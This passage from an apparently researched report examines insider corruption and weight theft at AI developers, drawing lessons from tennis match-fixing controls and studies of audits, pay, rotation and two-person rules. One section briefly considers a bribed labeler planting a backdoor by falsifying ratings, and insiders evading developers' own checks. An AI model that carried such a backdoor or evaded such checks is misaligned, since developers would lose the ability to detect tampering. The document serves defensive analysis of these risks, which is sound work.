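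In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders, so limits on its own network could not have prevented the leak. Neither company publicly identified the person responsible, and nobody has reported a bribe. The leakers may have been senior or junior. A developer that shares its weights has to rely on every recipient's staff to protect them, including people it doesn't know.

### Why were the accused all engineers?

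Ding was a software engineer, Li worked on Grok and Alfozan was an engineer on OpenAI's product team. None was a technician, help-desk worker, cleaner or data labeler. These cases are the most direct evidence from AI developers that low-level staff are not the main risk, although three people are too few to establish a pattern and only one has been convicted.

One explanation is that access and expertise matter more than pay. Ding used what he knew to found a company, and xAI accused Li of taking secrets as he left for a competitor. Only someone who understands the technology can use stolen secrets to advance their own career, so this kind of theft will nearly always involve engineers or researchers. Chris Harn and Eddie Tipton also needed expertise to rig their betting and lottery systems.

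Nobody is known to have bribed Ding, Li or Alfozan, so their cases are much better evidence about who steals on their own initiative than about whom an outsider would recruit. A government or rival company with its own experts doesn't need the insider to understand the secrets, and might settle for a technician or a cleaner.

Another possibility is that junior staff have also taken secrets but the thefts have not become public. Someone who stole weights for private use would have good reason to keep quiet, unlike the hackers who tried to extort money from Coinbase, and the developer might not notice because it would still have its own copy. A vendor that caught a worker might dismiss them without telling the police or even the developer. That Ding kept uploading for so long suggests that even a large company can overlook theft by its own engineers, who leave more computer records than cleaners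 do.

This explanation is weak because it would fit almost any lack of evidence. If corrupters were approaching many junior staff, some would probably report it, as the Tesla employee did. Few if any such reports from AI developers have become public, though companies have reasons to keep them private.

Corrupters may also have had little reason to target these workers so far. Any group of fraudsters can make money from stolen customer records, but running a leading model takes expensive chips, so stolen weights have fewer potential buyers. Some developers give their weights away, which further reduces demand for stolen ones. Attackers have also had easier ways in, such as the compromised software behind the Mercor breach. As developers close off those routes and their models become more valuable, bribing a technician may become more attractive.

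Access and expertise best explain the three cases, because they account for what Ding did and what xAI says Li did. They don't explain as well why no technician is known to have stolen weights. A shortage of buyers and the existence of easier routes seem to explain that better, though thefts may have gone undetected. A developer would learn more about its risks from a list of who can read the weights, change permissions or approve transfers than from a list of salaries. Pay could still matter when someone is choosing which of two people with the same access to corrupt.

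The known cases don't allow a fair comparison, but developers could make one by recording every suspicious approach to technicians, help-desk workers and engineers, including offers they refused. A low count would still be hard to interpret because staff may not report every approach.

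## Which integrity programs in sport have worked?

Tennis authorities have published enough figures to compare the years before and after a serious attempt to reduce match-fixing. Bookmakers sent about 75% fewer alerts about suspicious betting in 2025 than in 2018, while the authorities punished more than twice as many people. Fixing has probably become less common at the lowest level of the sport, but bookmakers may also be detecting a smaller share of it, and nobody has isolated the effect of any single measure.

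### What the tennis panel recommended

Lewis and colleagues made 12 recommendations in December 2018 and warned that there was no simple solution. The most disputed was to stop supplying official live scores from tournaments with total prize money of $15,000, which made up the lowest tier together with the $25,000 tournaments. The panel's interim report that April had proposed ending the supply from both, but the final report exempted the $25,000 events after the ITF, Sportradar and an association of bookmakers objected. The $15,000 events had produced about four times as many alerts since 2013 as the $25,000 events. If there were no betting on the $15,000 events, roughly 12,500 players would be of little use to a fixer.

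The panel also wanted tennis to concentrate prize money on fewer players and to schedule tournaments so that nobody gained by losing early. It asked for an independent integrity unit with more staff and its own betting expertise. It also recommended fuller compulsory training, better control over who could approach players, and a stronger duty to report corrupt offers.

### What tennis adopted

The governing bodies followed the advice on the integrity unit more closely than the rest. The Tennis Integrity Unit started with three people and expected to employ 17 by early 2019. Its budget rose from $2.4 million in 2016 to $6.1 million in 2020, according to the *Annual Review 2020* of the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA). The unit became the ITIA in January 2021, as a separate company with five independent directors and four from the governing bodies. The ITIA could bring charges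 itself, whereas officers of the governing bodies had brought them before. By 2025 it had 50 staff and spent $16.3 million a year, though both figures include anti-doping work.

The rules also became stricter in 2021. Players and officials must now report a corrupt approach even if nobody mentions money, and they may not discourage others from reporting one. Delaying or falsifying scores became a separate offense.

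Progress on live scores was slower. ITF (2019) announced that it would offer bookmakers up to 3,500 fewer matches that year than in 2018 and stop supplying live scores from $15,000 events in 2021. It made this last step conditional on $8 million of other measures, including passes for tournament areas, video recording and on-site integrity staff.

The ITF does not appear to have announced that it completed the withdrawal. Its current data contract covers more than 66,000 matches a year (ITF, 2025), although some may be outside the lowest tier. The ITF also has a financial reason to keep selling scores. Its income from data rights rose from $11.4 million in 2021 to $20.8 million in 2022, according to Sportcal. The panel had urged the other governing bodies to replace the income the ITF would lose, but they had made no clear commitment to do so by the time of the panel's final report.

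Players' incentives improved less than the panel had hoped. The ITF launched a restructured tour in January 2019, limiting each tournament to a single week so that it would not overlap with the next. But that August, after complaints from players, men's tennis restored world-ranking points to the lowest tier, which undid part of the planned separation between professionals and beginners. The ITF rules for 2025 still set total prize money at $15,000 for the lowest men's level, and set it at $30,000 for the next. US prices rose by more than a quarter between 2018 and 2025, so both sums buy less than the $15,000 and $25,000 offered at those levels in 2018.

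### Alerts before and after

The figures below cover only alerts from the betting industry, not tips from players or the public. The figures up to 2018 come from Lewis and colleagues, who projected the figure for the last month. The later ones come from the ITIA's reports, including its *Annual Review* for 2021 and *Annual Review 2025*, and from KSL, an American news site.

| Up to the final report | Alerts | Since the final report | Alerts |
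|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 24 | 2019 | 138 |
| 2013 | 42 | 2020 | 77 |
| 2014 | 64 | 2021 | 113 |
| 2015 | 220 | 2022 | 109 |
| 2016 | 291 | 2023 | 101 |
| 2017 | 256 | 2024 | 95 |
| 2018 | 265 | 2025 | 68 |

The pandemic stopped professional tennis for about five months in 2020, so that year's figure is misleadingly low. Alerts to the ITIA have also risen recently, from nine in the first quarter of 2025 to 21 in the first quarter of 2026.

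Alerts fell at every level, but by different amounts:

| Level | Alerts in 2018 | Alerts in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 events | 170 | 20 | −88% |
| $25,000 events and their successors | 42 | 13 | −69% |
| Middle tier | 44 | 33 | −25% |
| Main tours and Grand Slams | 9 | 2 | −78% |

The large fall at $15,000 events could mean that withdrawing live scores worked as the panel would have hoped, or that bookmakers stopped watching those matches. In-play bets, which people place during a match, make up over 95% of the tennis markets that members of the bookmakers' association offer at ITF level, according to InterGame. Without official scores, a licensed bookmaker may offer few bets on a match and so have nothing to report. Bettors could still use unlicensed websites that send no alerts.

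Reduced visibility does not easily explain the sudden drop in 2019, when alerts fell by 127. In 2018 bookmakers sent about one alert for every 213 matches at $15,000 events. At that rate, removing 3,500 matches would have cut alerts by only about 16, or by more if the ITF withdrew the riskiest matches first. Alerts also fell sharply at $25,000 events, where the panel had allowed the sale of scores to continue.

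The integrity unit credited the 2019 decline partly to the deterrent effect of tougher penalties and partly to stronger tournament structures (SBC News, 2020). That is plausible, but the unit was judging its own work. Fixers may also have learned to place smaller bets that bookmakers would not notice, as Grigor Sargsyan's ring did.

Another possibility is that fixers moved to events outside the main professional tours. The *2025 Sports Betting Integrity Report* from the bookmaker-run International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) counted 74 tennis alerts in 2025, 29 of them for events outside those tours. A comparable figure from before 2018 would show whether such alerts had increased.

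The number of people punished for corruption in tennis rose from 21 in 2018 to 24 in 2021, 41 in 2023 and 47 in 2025. Punishments can come years after the offense, so the rise does not mean that fixing increased. The 2025 total, for example, includes five French players linked to Sargsyan, whom police arrested in 2018. Procedures have also become faster. Since 2021 the agency has been able to agree on a penalty with someone who admits an offense, and since 2025 it has been able to punish people who ignore the charges without sending the case to a hearing officer.

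Most of the cases the ITIA proved in 2025 had not triggered an alert, so the alert figures miss a good deal of corruption. Still, the fall in alerts was large, it extended to matches that bookmakers could still monitor, and it came while the integrity unit was growing. Fixing therefore seems more likely than not to have fallen to some extent.

### Would bettors simply use unofficial scores?

Sportradar, the company that bought the ITF's live scores, argued that ending the sales could make corruption worse. David Lampitt, one of Sportradar's managing directors, called the proposals "archaic" and said they could work only with a complete blackout of data from the tournaments, which would make it hard for organizers to attract interest and sponsors (SBC News, 2018). Without a blackout, someone at the court could send the scores to bookmakers, or bookmakers could copy them from the internet.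 The sport would then lose control of the data, and bookmakers might cooperate less with investigators.

Sportradar had a strong financial interest in the outcome. Its agreement with the ITF was worth more than $14 million a year, according to *ITF stops live scoring at 15K events, part of anti-corruption measures*. The ITF and the bookmakers' association also profited from the sales and made similar arguments. The integrity unit and the other governing bodies thought the benefits of ending the sales would outweigh the risk.

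Lewis and colleagues accepted part of the objection. They had decided against ending sales from the men's middle tier, where a ban could have backfired, because most matches there were already available on video and people had been collecting unofficial scores as early as 2005.

The panel thought the risk was much smaller at $15,000 events, as long as official scores remained available from $25,000 events. Those events would satisfy most of the demand for tennis betting at all hours, leaving little profit in sending someone to report scores from a more obscure tournament. The panel also wanted contracts that would cut off official data to any bookmaker that used unofficial scores. Tournament staff could look for people sending scores from the stands, which should be easy with so few spectators. Online coverage would also be delayed.

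Sportradar and its allies preferred to withhold scores only for particular players, matches or events that looked risky. The panel also wanted this power, but thought it wasn't enough when thousands of players were vulnerable. It conceded that the outcome was uncertain and asked the integrity unit to keep assessing the results.

The results are inconclusive. In 2020, while the withdrawal was under way, 60 of the 77 alerts still came from $15,000 events. In 2025, 20 alerts came from these events, so people were still betting on them. If the ITF had stopped supplying official scores by then, some bookmakers were probably using unofficial ones, as Sportradar had predicted, though apparently on a small scale. If it had not, the ITF never fully carried out the panel's main recommendation.

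There is better evidence that selling the scores did harm in the first place. In its interim report, the panel saw a "strong causal connection" between the sales and the problems that followed (quoted in Sports Integrity Initiative, 2018).

### Betting monitoring in football

Football relies on similar monitoring. IBIA's members sent 66 football alerts in 2021, according to Sports Betting Operator, and 110 in 2025.

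The increase could reflect more corruption in football, better detection, or both. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) attributes a 29% rise in alerts across all sports in 2025 to wider monitoring and better analysis. Some fixers may also have moved from tennis to football, where the stakes can be larger, but the figures cannot confirm this.

Monitoring helps catch people. SBC News (2026) reports that investigations based on IBIA's data proved 54 matches corrupt in 2025, and that the association's alerts led to penalties for 24 players in various sports. IBIA sent 300 alerts that year, but many of the 54 matches may date from earlier years, so the two figures don't give a success rate.

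It is harder to tell whether monitoring prevents match-fixing. A good test would compare similar leagues with and without monitoring, but monitoring is what generates alerts, so the leagues without it would produce few no matter how corrupt they were. The best evidence of deterrence comes from sumo, where signs of rigging disappeared while the press was covering allegations of it.

### Courses, duties and confidential lines

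Tennis requires players, officials and tournament staff to complete an online integrity course. More than 37,500 people had completed it by the end of 2018, but alerts were still near their peak, so the course was not enough on its own. It has since become longer, and in 2025 tennis extended the requirement to coaches and agents.

The ITIA reports that the course was completed more than 10,000 times in 2025, but it does not report whether the people who took it behaved differently afterwards. Because everyone has to take the course, there is no untrained group for comparison. No public study appears to have compared later fixing among athletes who took such a course with fixing among similar athletes who did not. Tests and questionnaires can measure whether people know the rules and disapprove of fixing, but not what they would do if they were short of money and a friend offered them $2,000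 to fix a match.

The ITIA's board agreed in 2021 to begin work on a continuous survey of players' attitudes, but the ITIA does not seem to have published any results. Repeating the panel's 2017 survey would be more informative. In that survey, 14.5% of players reported first-hand knowledge of fixing. A lower share among players who entered the sport after 2018 would be evidence, independent of bookmakers, that corruption had fallen.

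Rules that require people to report corrupt approaches let investigators punish someone for staying silent even when they cannot prove that a match was fixed. In 2020, for example, the integrity unit suspended a Venezuelan official, Armando Belardi, for two and a half years for failing to report approaches and not fully cooperating. Such rules can also give an honest player an excuse to refuse, since even listening to an offer creates an obligation to report it.

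But the duty to report does not seem to have made reporting normal. It already existed in 2017, when players told the panel that corruption often went unreported. A strict duty can also discourage late reports, because someone who waited a month would have to admit to an offense.

A confidential line may make reporting easier. In September 2025 the ITIA launched The Line, a WhatsApp service that can be used anonymously. Earlier ITIA research had found that difficulty making contact and fear of being identified discouraged players from reporting. By the end of the year the service had received 54 messages, of which about 14% (seven or eight) reported a corrupt approach.

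Most of the other messages concerned doping rules, such as whether a medicine was allowed. This may help, because a player who has already asked the agency about cold medicine may find it easier to write again about a bribe. Only eight of the 54 messages were anonymous. The agency has not said whether the people who reported approaches would otherwise have used another channel, or whether their reports led to any penalties.

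### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence supports an effect on corruption, with the strongest first.

| Measure | Knowledge, attitudes and reporting | Corruption itself |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting betting on obscure matches | Not measured | Moderate: alerts rose after live scores went on sale and fell most where tennis began to withdraw them, but visibility changed too |
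| Betting monitoring, investigation and bans | Not measured | Moderate for catching fixers, weak for deterring them |
| Confidential reporting lines | Some use, including reports of approaches | No published results |
| Duty to report approaches | Poor compliance according to players in 2017 | Makes some punishments possible, but no measured effect on fixing |
| Compulsory courses | Many completions, but no published change in attitudes | No published results |
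| Higher prize money at the lowest level | Not measured | Barely tried |

The effects of the top two measures, banning bad actors and removing betting from matches, are hard to separate because tennis strengthened both after 2018. Removing betting takes away any fixer's reason to approach someone about a match, whereas a ban still leaves other fixers free to try.

Courses and prize money rank low more because evidence is missing than because they have been shown to fail. Courses also cost little, and people need to know the rules and whom to contact before they can report an approach properly.

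### Why AI developers lack a comparable signal

Monitoring works in tennis because a fixer usually has to place a bet to make money. The bookmaker loses money if the bet succeeds, so it has its own reason to look for corruption. It can do this from another country, without access to the player or the tournament. It then warns investigators, often on the day of the match.

Someone who pays a labeler to falsify ratings does not need to bet on the outcome. They might benefit months later, for example by using a backdoor in private, and no third party would lose money in a way that revealed the tampering. Outsiders usually cannot check the training data because the developer and its vendors hold it. If the developer and vendors miss the tampering, there may be no one else to report it.

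Theft sometimes comes to light from outside, as it did at Coinbase, but only when the thief reveals it.

Developers can run some checks of their own, such as hidden test questions, repeated ratings and searches of stored transcripts. But these find only what the developer thinks to look for, and an insider who knows how they work may be able to avoid them.

Tennis investigators also depend on tips, seized phones and cooperation with the police, all of which could help an AI developer that already had a suspect. The lack of a betting market would be a greater problem when the developer tried to judge whether its prevention efforts worked. It could count the people it had trained and the approaches they reported, but it would have no outside figure like the tennis betting alerts to suggest whether tampering had become less common.

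## Do higher pay, audits, rotation and two-person rules reduce corruption?

Studies of corruption outside sport give the most support to checks by outsiders who gain nothing from a good report. Some measured corruption by digging into a road to see whether the builders used the gravel they billed for, or by repeating a pollution test to see whether an auditor told the truth. Higher pay has helped mainly where someone was also checking, and in Ghana a large raise was followed by larger bribes. Most of the evidence on rotation and two-person rules comes from students playing games for small sums. In one game, adding a second decision-maker made corruption more common.

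### Higher pay

A raise increases the earnings a person would lose if caught (L in the bribery inequality). According to the World Bank paper *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, Argentina, Georgia, Ghana, Peru and Singapore have all raised officials' pay to reduce corruption, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed.

*Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 2001) found less corruption in countries that paid civil servants more. But honest governments may also collect more tax and therefore be able to pay their staff more, so higher pay could be a result of low corruption rather than its cause.

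An earlier version of the study, *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), compared two explanations. If officials take bribes only until they have what they consider a fair income, pay should matter a great deal. If they weigh each bribe against the risk of losing their job, pay should matter less, because bribes can be much larger than a salary. The data could not settle which explanation was right. *Money matters* adds that the most-cited comparisons between countries use data that are decades old, cover few countries or mainly measure senior officials' pay.

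Ghana provides a better test because one group of officials received a large raise and others did not. In July 2010 the government doubled police salaries, partly to stop officers from taking bribes on the roads. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, by Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, used drivers' records of every payment on more than 2,100 truck trips between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, from 2006 to 2012. It compared Ghana's police with its customs officers and with officials in Burkina Faso.

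After the raise, the police spent 19% longer pressing drivers for money, and the average bribe per stop rose by 25–28%, or about 25 cents. They let 19% of trucks through without a payment, up from 10%, but they stopped trucks more often, so drivers paid about as many bribes as before and the bribes were larger.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang warn that police bribes may already have been rising before 2010, so the raise may not explain the whole increase, but they found no sign that it reduced bribery. The government had not stepped up enforcement alongside the raise, and if p, the chance of punishment, is close to zero, doubling L changes almost nothing. That explains why the raise failed, but not why bribes grew. The researchers suggest that the raise changed how much income officers thought they deserved. A taxi driver told them that the police had become "more important" people and now expected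 to live accordingly.

Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang cite several earlier laboratory studies, including *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility*, in which higher pay instead made people less corrupt.

A crackdown on corruption in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires in 1996 and 1997 may help explain the disagreement. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) examined what hospitals paid for identical basic supplies, since an unusually high price can hide a kickback. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their original level.

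Pay made no difference in the first phase, when auditing was probably at its strictest. Once auditing was at a moderate level, higher pay went with lower prices. This was not a randomized experiment, and some of the savings may have come from buyers who were careless rather than corrupt. But the inequality predicts the same pattern. Suppose a corrupter offers $5,000 to the American labeler who earns $22,620 a year and would lose two years' pay if punished. Leaving out other penalties and conscience, the effect of doubling the labeler's pay depends on the chance of punishment:

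| Chance of punishment | Expected loss at current pay | Expected loss at double pay | Effect of the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $45 | $90 | None, because the bribe is worth taking either way |
| 10% | $4,524 | $9,048 | The bribe is no longer worth taking |
| 50% | $22,620 | $45,240 | None, because the bribe was never worth taking |

*Pay for honesty*, from the anti-corruption research center U4, draws on research in Latin American hospitals. It concludes that raising pay is unlikely to work where corruption generally goes unpunished, and similarly recommends combining better pay with basic audits and prosecution.

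L can also include the profit a person expects from later bribes or thefts. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied an Indian program that guarantees paid work. When the legal wage rose, officials who claimed wages for work nobody had done could steal more each time, but they also had more future theft to protect, which made them more careful. This caution reduced the effect of the wage increase on theft by roughly 64%. Someone whose job is about to end no longer has this reason to be careful, or the fear of losing wages.

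### Audits

The best evidence on audits comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to build a road with government money. Before construction, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that the central audit agency would definitely audit them. The others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, asked suppliers about prices and interviewed villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what each village claimed to have spent.

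About 27.7% of the money was missing in villages that faced the usual chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages certain to be audited, a reduction of almost a third. One statistical method gave a reduction of only 4.8 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, but most of the others gave seven to nine points. Villages audited only after construction did about as well as those the auditors also visited during it, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

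In Olken's study, almost a fifth of the money was missing even when an audit was certain, because an audit does not always lead to punishment. The auditors found fault with 90% of the villages, but mostly over paperwork such as missing receipts, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main penalty was probably embarrassment, since the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years, and missing spending there fell to an estimated 6%.

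In the villages that expected an audit, project officials gave more jobs to their relatives, so some officials may have switched to a benefit the auditors did not examine.

Olken also invited villagers to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and gave some of them anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but the total amount missing hardly changed. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to check, but not missing materials. The forms helped only when they were handed out by schools rather than by the village government, which could steer them toward its supporters.

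Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the data and found that the villagers' efforts reduced missing spending only where no audit was due. People may stop looking for problems when they think professionals will do it, so an organization that introduces audits should not assume that staff will keep reporting what they see.

Audits have also worked on a larger scale. *Audits and quality government* cites two studies in which random audits of Brazil's municipal governments reduced the misuse of federal funds. *From Gray Income to Maternal and Infant Health Gains* found that anti-corruption inspections in Chinese hospitals reduced childbirth complications. Doctors who lost income from kickbacks seem to have provided more legitimate care, such as prenatal visits, and some doctors left.

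### When the auditor is corrupt

An audit is of little use if the auditor has a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories had to submit yearly reports from private auditors. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who risked losing a client by reporting bad news. Some auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost to take.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on a random half of 473 factories. They assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent team repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

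Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. The results for airborne particles show what the auditors had been doing. Under the old system, they reported a suspiciously large share of factories as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it):

| Readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
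|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the repeat tests | 19% | 14% |

Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest people with honest ones. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about their pollution.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Their other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. An organization that copied only the central payments, without the repeat tests, might see less improvement.

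Random rechecks, like hidden test questions for labelers, are better suited to catching people who cheat habitually than someone who lies once for a large bribe. If each factory had a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsified a single report would escape 80% of the time.

### Rotation

Rotating staff between posts is meant to break up relationships between corrupt officials and the people who bribe them. The German government introduced rotation for sensitive posts in 1998, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn.

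In each of 30 rounds, Abbink randomly paired a student playing a firm with a student playing an official. In an earlier version of the game, the same two students had played together throughout. The firm could offer the official a bribe. The official could then make a decision that gave the firm 20 points but took six from the official and three from each of the 16 other players. An official who accepted a bribe didn't have to make that decision. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their winnings.

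When firms and officials were paired at random, the average bribe offered fell by 44%. Officials made the harmful decision in 14.3% of rounds, down from 43.3%. Firms had less reason to trust an official they might not meet again, and officials could not count on another bribe from the same firm.

Later experiments mostly found that rotation reduced corrupt behavior by officials, but their results for bribers were mixed. In Fisar, Krčál and colleagues' *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (2020), rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favors less often to strangers. German students in the role of firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes.

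Rotation is hard to test in real offices because, as Abbink points out, governments often act against bribery after a scandal, when staff are likely to be more careful anyway. His experiment left out the drawbacks of rotation. New staff need training and may overlook fraud that an experienced person would notice. Customs agencies still move officials between offices at regular intervals, and U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* reviews this practice.

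Rotation also does little when a corrupter needs only one favor. The thieves who bought João Nazareno Roque's login at C&M Software moved the money in a single night, so a job change scheduled for the next month would not have stopped them.

### Two-person rules

Requiring two people to approve an action should make corruption much rarer if they decide independently. If each has a 25% chance of agreeing to a corrupt deal, both will agree only about 6% of the time. But in a game with 192 participants in Munich, Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found that requiring two people made corruption more common.

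A player could send a bribe either to one official or to two who had to decide together. A corrupt decision helped the briber but did greater harm to other participants or reduced a donation to Doctors Without Borders. If the two officials disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt decision.

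Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official, 47% with two who each received the full bribe, and 42% with two who split it. Schikora's analysis of the messages suggests that talk of profit reduced concern for the people harmed. The pairs also seemed better at recognizing that returning a favor would bring more bribes.

The game differs from most workplaces in ways that favor corruption. The same two officials worked together for all ten rounds, the bribe reached both at once, and neither could report the other. A real insider would usually have to approach a colleague, who might go to the police. Schikora's result is a reason to worry about partners who know each other and share the gains, but it is weaker evidence about a second person who checks the work separately.

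Other experiments on the two-person rule have had mixed results. Horten's *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle* counts three laboratory studies, two of which found that the rule increased corruption. In the third, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people on the briber's side had to agree. This requirement made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

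Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, reviewed real insider cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warn organizations against assuming that insiders won't conspire. In one case, thieves robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast of about £26 million in 2004. Two managers were needed to open the vault, so the gang held both men's families hostage. In another, two bodyguards of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi arranged to be on duty together and assassinated her in 1984.

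A set of known failures cannot show how often two-person rules prevent crimes, because people deterred by the rules seldom appear in the records. But the Gandhi case does suggest that people should not choose their own partners. If 10% of staff are corruptible, two people picked at random will both be corruptible about 1% of the time. If a corruptible person can instead choose a friend as a partner, and the friend has a 50% chance of agreeing to take part, the figure rises to 5%.

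### Screening and continuing checks

Background checks look for warning signs such as a criminal record, heavy debts or false statements on an application. Bunn and Sagan warn against relying on them, because a person's circumstances and loyalties can change after hiring. Threats can also work on someone with a clean record, as they did at the Northern Bank.

Nuclear organizations keep checking their staff. The US Department of Defense's Personnel Reliability Program requires an initial investigation and medical evaluation for people who work with nuclear weapons. Supervisors, doctors and colleagues must then report changes that could affect reliability, such as drug use or money trouble. In the mid-1970s the program covered about 120,000 people and removed roughly 5,000 a year.

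These figures show that the program was active, but not whether it prevented theft or sabotage, because nobody knows how many of those 5,000 people would have done harm. No published study appears to have measured the program's effect on insider crime. Serious nuclear insider crimes are so rare that comparing screened and unscreened staff would require an enormous number of people, and no government would give unscreened staff access to weapons for an experiment.

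Some cases show the limits of the reliability program. In 2014 the US Air Force revealed that dozens of missile launch officers at a base in Montana, all subject to the program, had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Colleagues were supposed to report problems but had kept quiet, and investigators came across the cheating while looking into drug possession.

Organizations may also fail to act on warning signs. Bunn and Sagan discuss Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who kept his access to anthrax for years despite a history of serious psychological problems. The FBI concluded that he had mailed the anthrax that killed five people in 2001.

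Screening also flags many harmless people when the crime is rare. Suppose 10 of an organization's 10,000 staff would sell their access, and a check identifies eight of them but also wrongly flags 4% of everyone else. It will flag about 400 honest people. If the employer dismisses everyone flagged, others will learn to hide their debts or illnesses, which makes them easier to blackmail. Helping staff with money trouble might be more useful than asking them about it again, though its effect hasn't been measured either.

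### Do these findings apply to skilled, remote and subcontracted work?

The Gujarat experiment is the closest match to AI testing. Its auditors had technical degrees, worked for outside firms and reported on someone else's performance, much as AI testers do. Random assignment, independent payment and rechecks should therefore work well for AI testing too, if someone can repeat the work and get a comparable result. This was possible with pollution readings but is harder with judgments on which honest experts disagree.

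Remote work makes some rechecks cheaper because nobody has to visit a factory. But the Indonesian audits probably worked partly through the fear of shame and of losing an election, and neither is much of a threat to an anonymous contractor. Dismissal is also a weaker threat if the contractor can sign up with another company the next day. Audits of such workers may need a more definite penalty to have the same effect.

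A raise may be a poor way to deter short-term contractors, who have few wages left to lose. If the American labeler had four weeks of work left and a 5% chance of punishment, doubling the wage would increase the expected loss from $87 to only $174. With a secure year of work at the original wage, the expected loss would be about $1,130. A client that pays its supplier more also cannot assume the extra money reaches the workers.

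Higher pay may not increase bribes among labelers and technicians as it did among police in Ghana. The police could stop passing trucks and demand money, but most labelers and technicians have no comparable stream of people to extort. The general lesson that higher pay achieves little when nobody is checking probably still applies.

Rotating an official to another town may break contact with a briber, but a briber can phone a remote worker who has been moved to different work. Unpredictable assignments could still help, because the briber would not know in advance whether the worker would get the relevant task. This is practical for simple tasks, but only a few people may be qualified for specialized ones.

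The same shortage affects two-person rules. When only two people understand a subject, they probably know each other, and one may approve the other's work out of trust. Remote workers at different companies are less likely to be friends, but they may also approve work without reading it if they are paid by the task. The laboratory games tested neither situation.

Continuing checks on staff are the hardest to transfer because they depend on supervisors and colleagues who see a person often enough to notice a change. A contractor's supervisor may never meet the worker, and many of the data workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey had not been in their jobs long.

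## What do AI developers do about insiders now, and which measures suit which jobs?

AI developers publish much more about protecting model weights than about preventing dishonest labeling or testing. The measures they describe therefore suit engineers better than they suit the vendors' reviewers and platform red-teamers who best match the three-part profile. Most of what the public knows about these measures comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders can rarely check it.

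### What developers say they do

Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes a detailed but non-binding list of the controls it was planning in October 2024 for ASL-3, then its next security standard. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason and getting approval, and research tools would let them work without direct access. The company also planned to plant fake weights to expose thieves, sweep its offices for listening devices and simulate attacks by insiders. Many of the controls on the list were already in place. When Anthropic brought ASL-3 into force in May 2025, it announced a two-person rule for access to weights and early limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

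However, Anthropic does not promise that ASL-3 will stop the insiders best able to steal the weights. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." In May 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone a government has compromised. The current policy, in force since July 2026, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. The exclusion therefore probably still applies to the minimum Anthropic promises, though its actual defenses may be stronger.

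Anthropic argued that the main danger ASL-3 addresses, help with chemical or biological weapons, arises when many people can use a model without safeguards. It considered a reliable way around the safeguards more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights. The first argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, since anyone with suitable computers could then run the model. The second argument provides little reassurance about a corrupter, who needs only one employee.

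For models that can automate AI research, the policy recommends controls that keep even malicious insiders with the greatest access from gaining significant help in causing a catastrophe. These controls would apply to contractors and employees, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. It plans to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behavior by people or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with its published principles. The search of training data might catch tampering by a labeler.

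OpenAI tightened its physical and network security in 2025. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes fingerprint scanners in some office areas, offline computers for the most sensitive technology, and a rule that blocks outside connections unless someone has explicitly approved them. These measures did not keep a hidden recorder out of an executive conference room in September 2026. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI also dismissed members of its insider-risk team in 2025.

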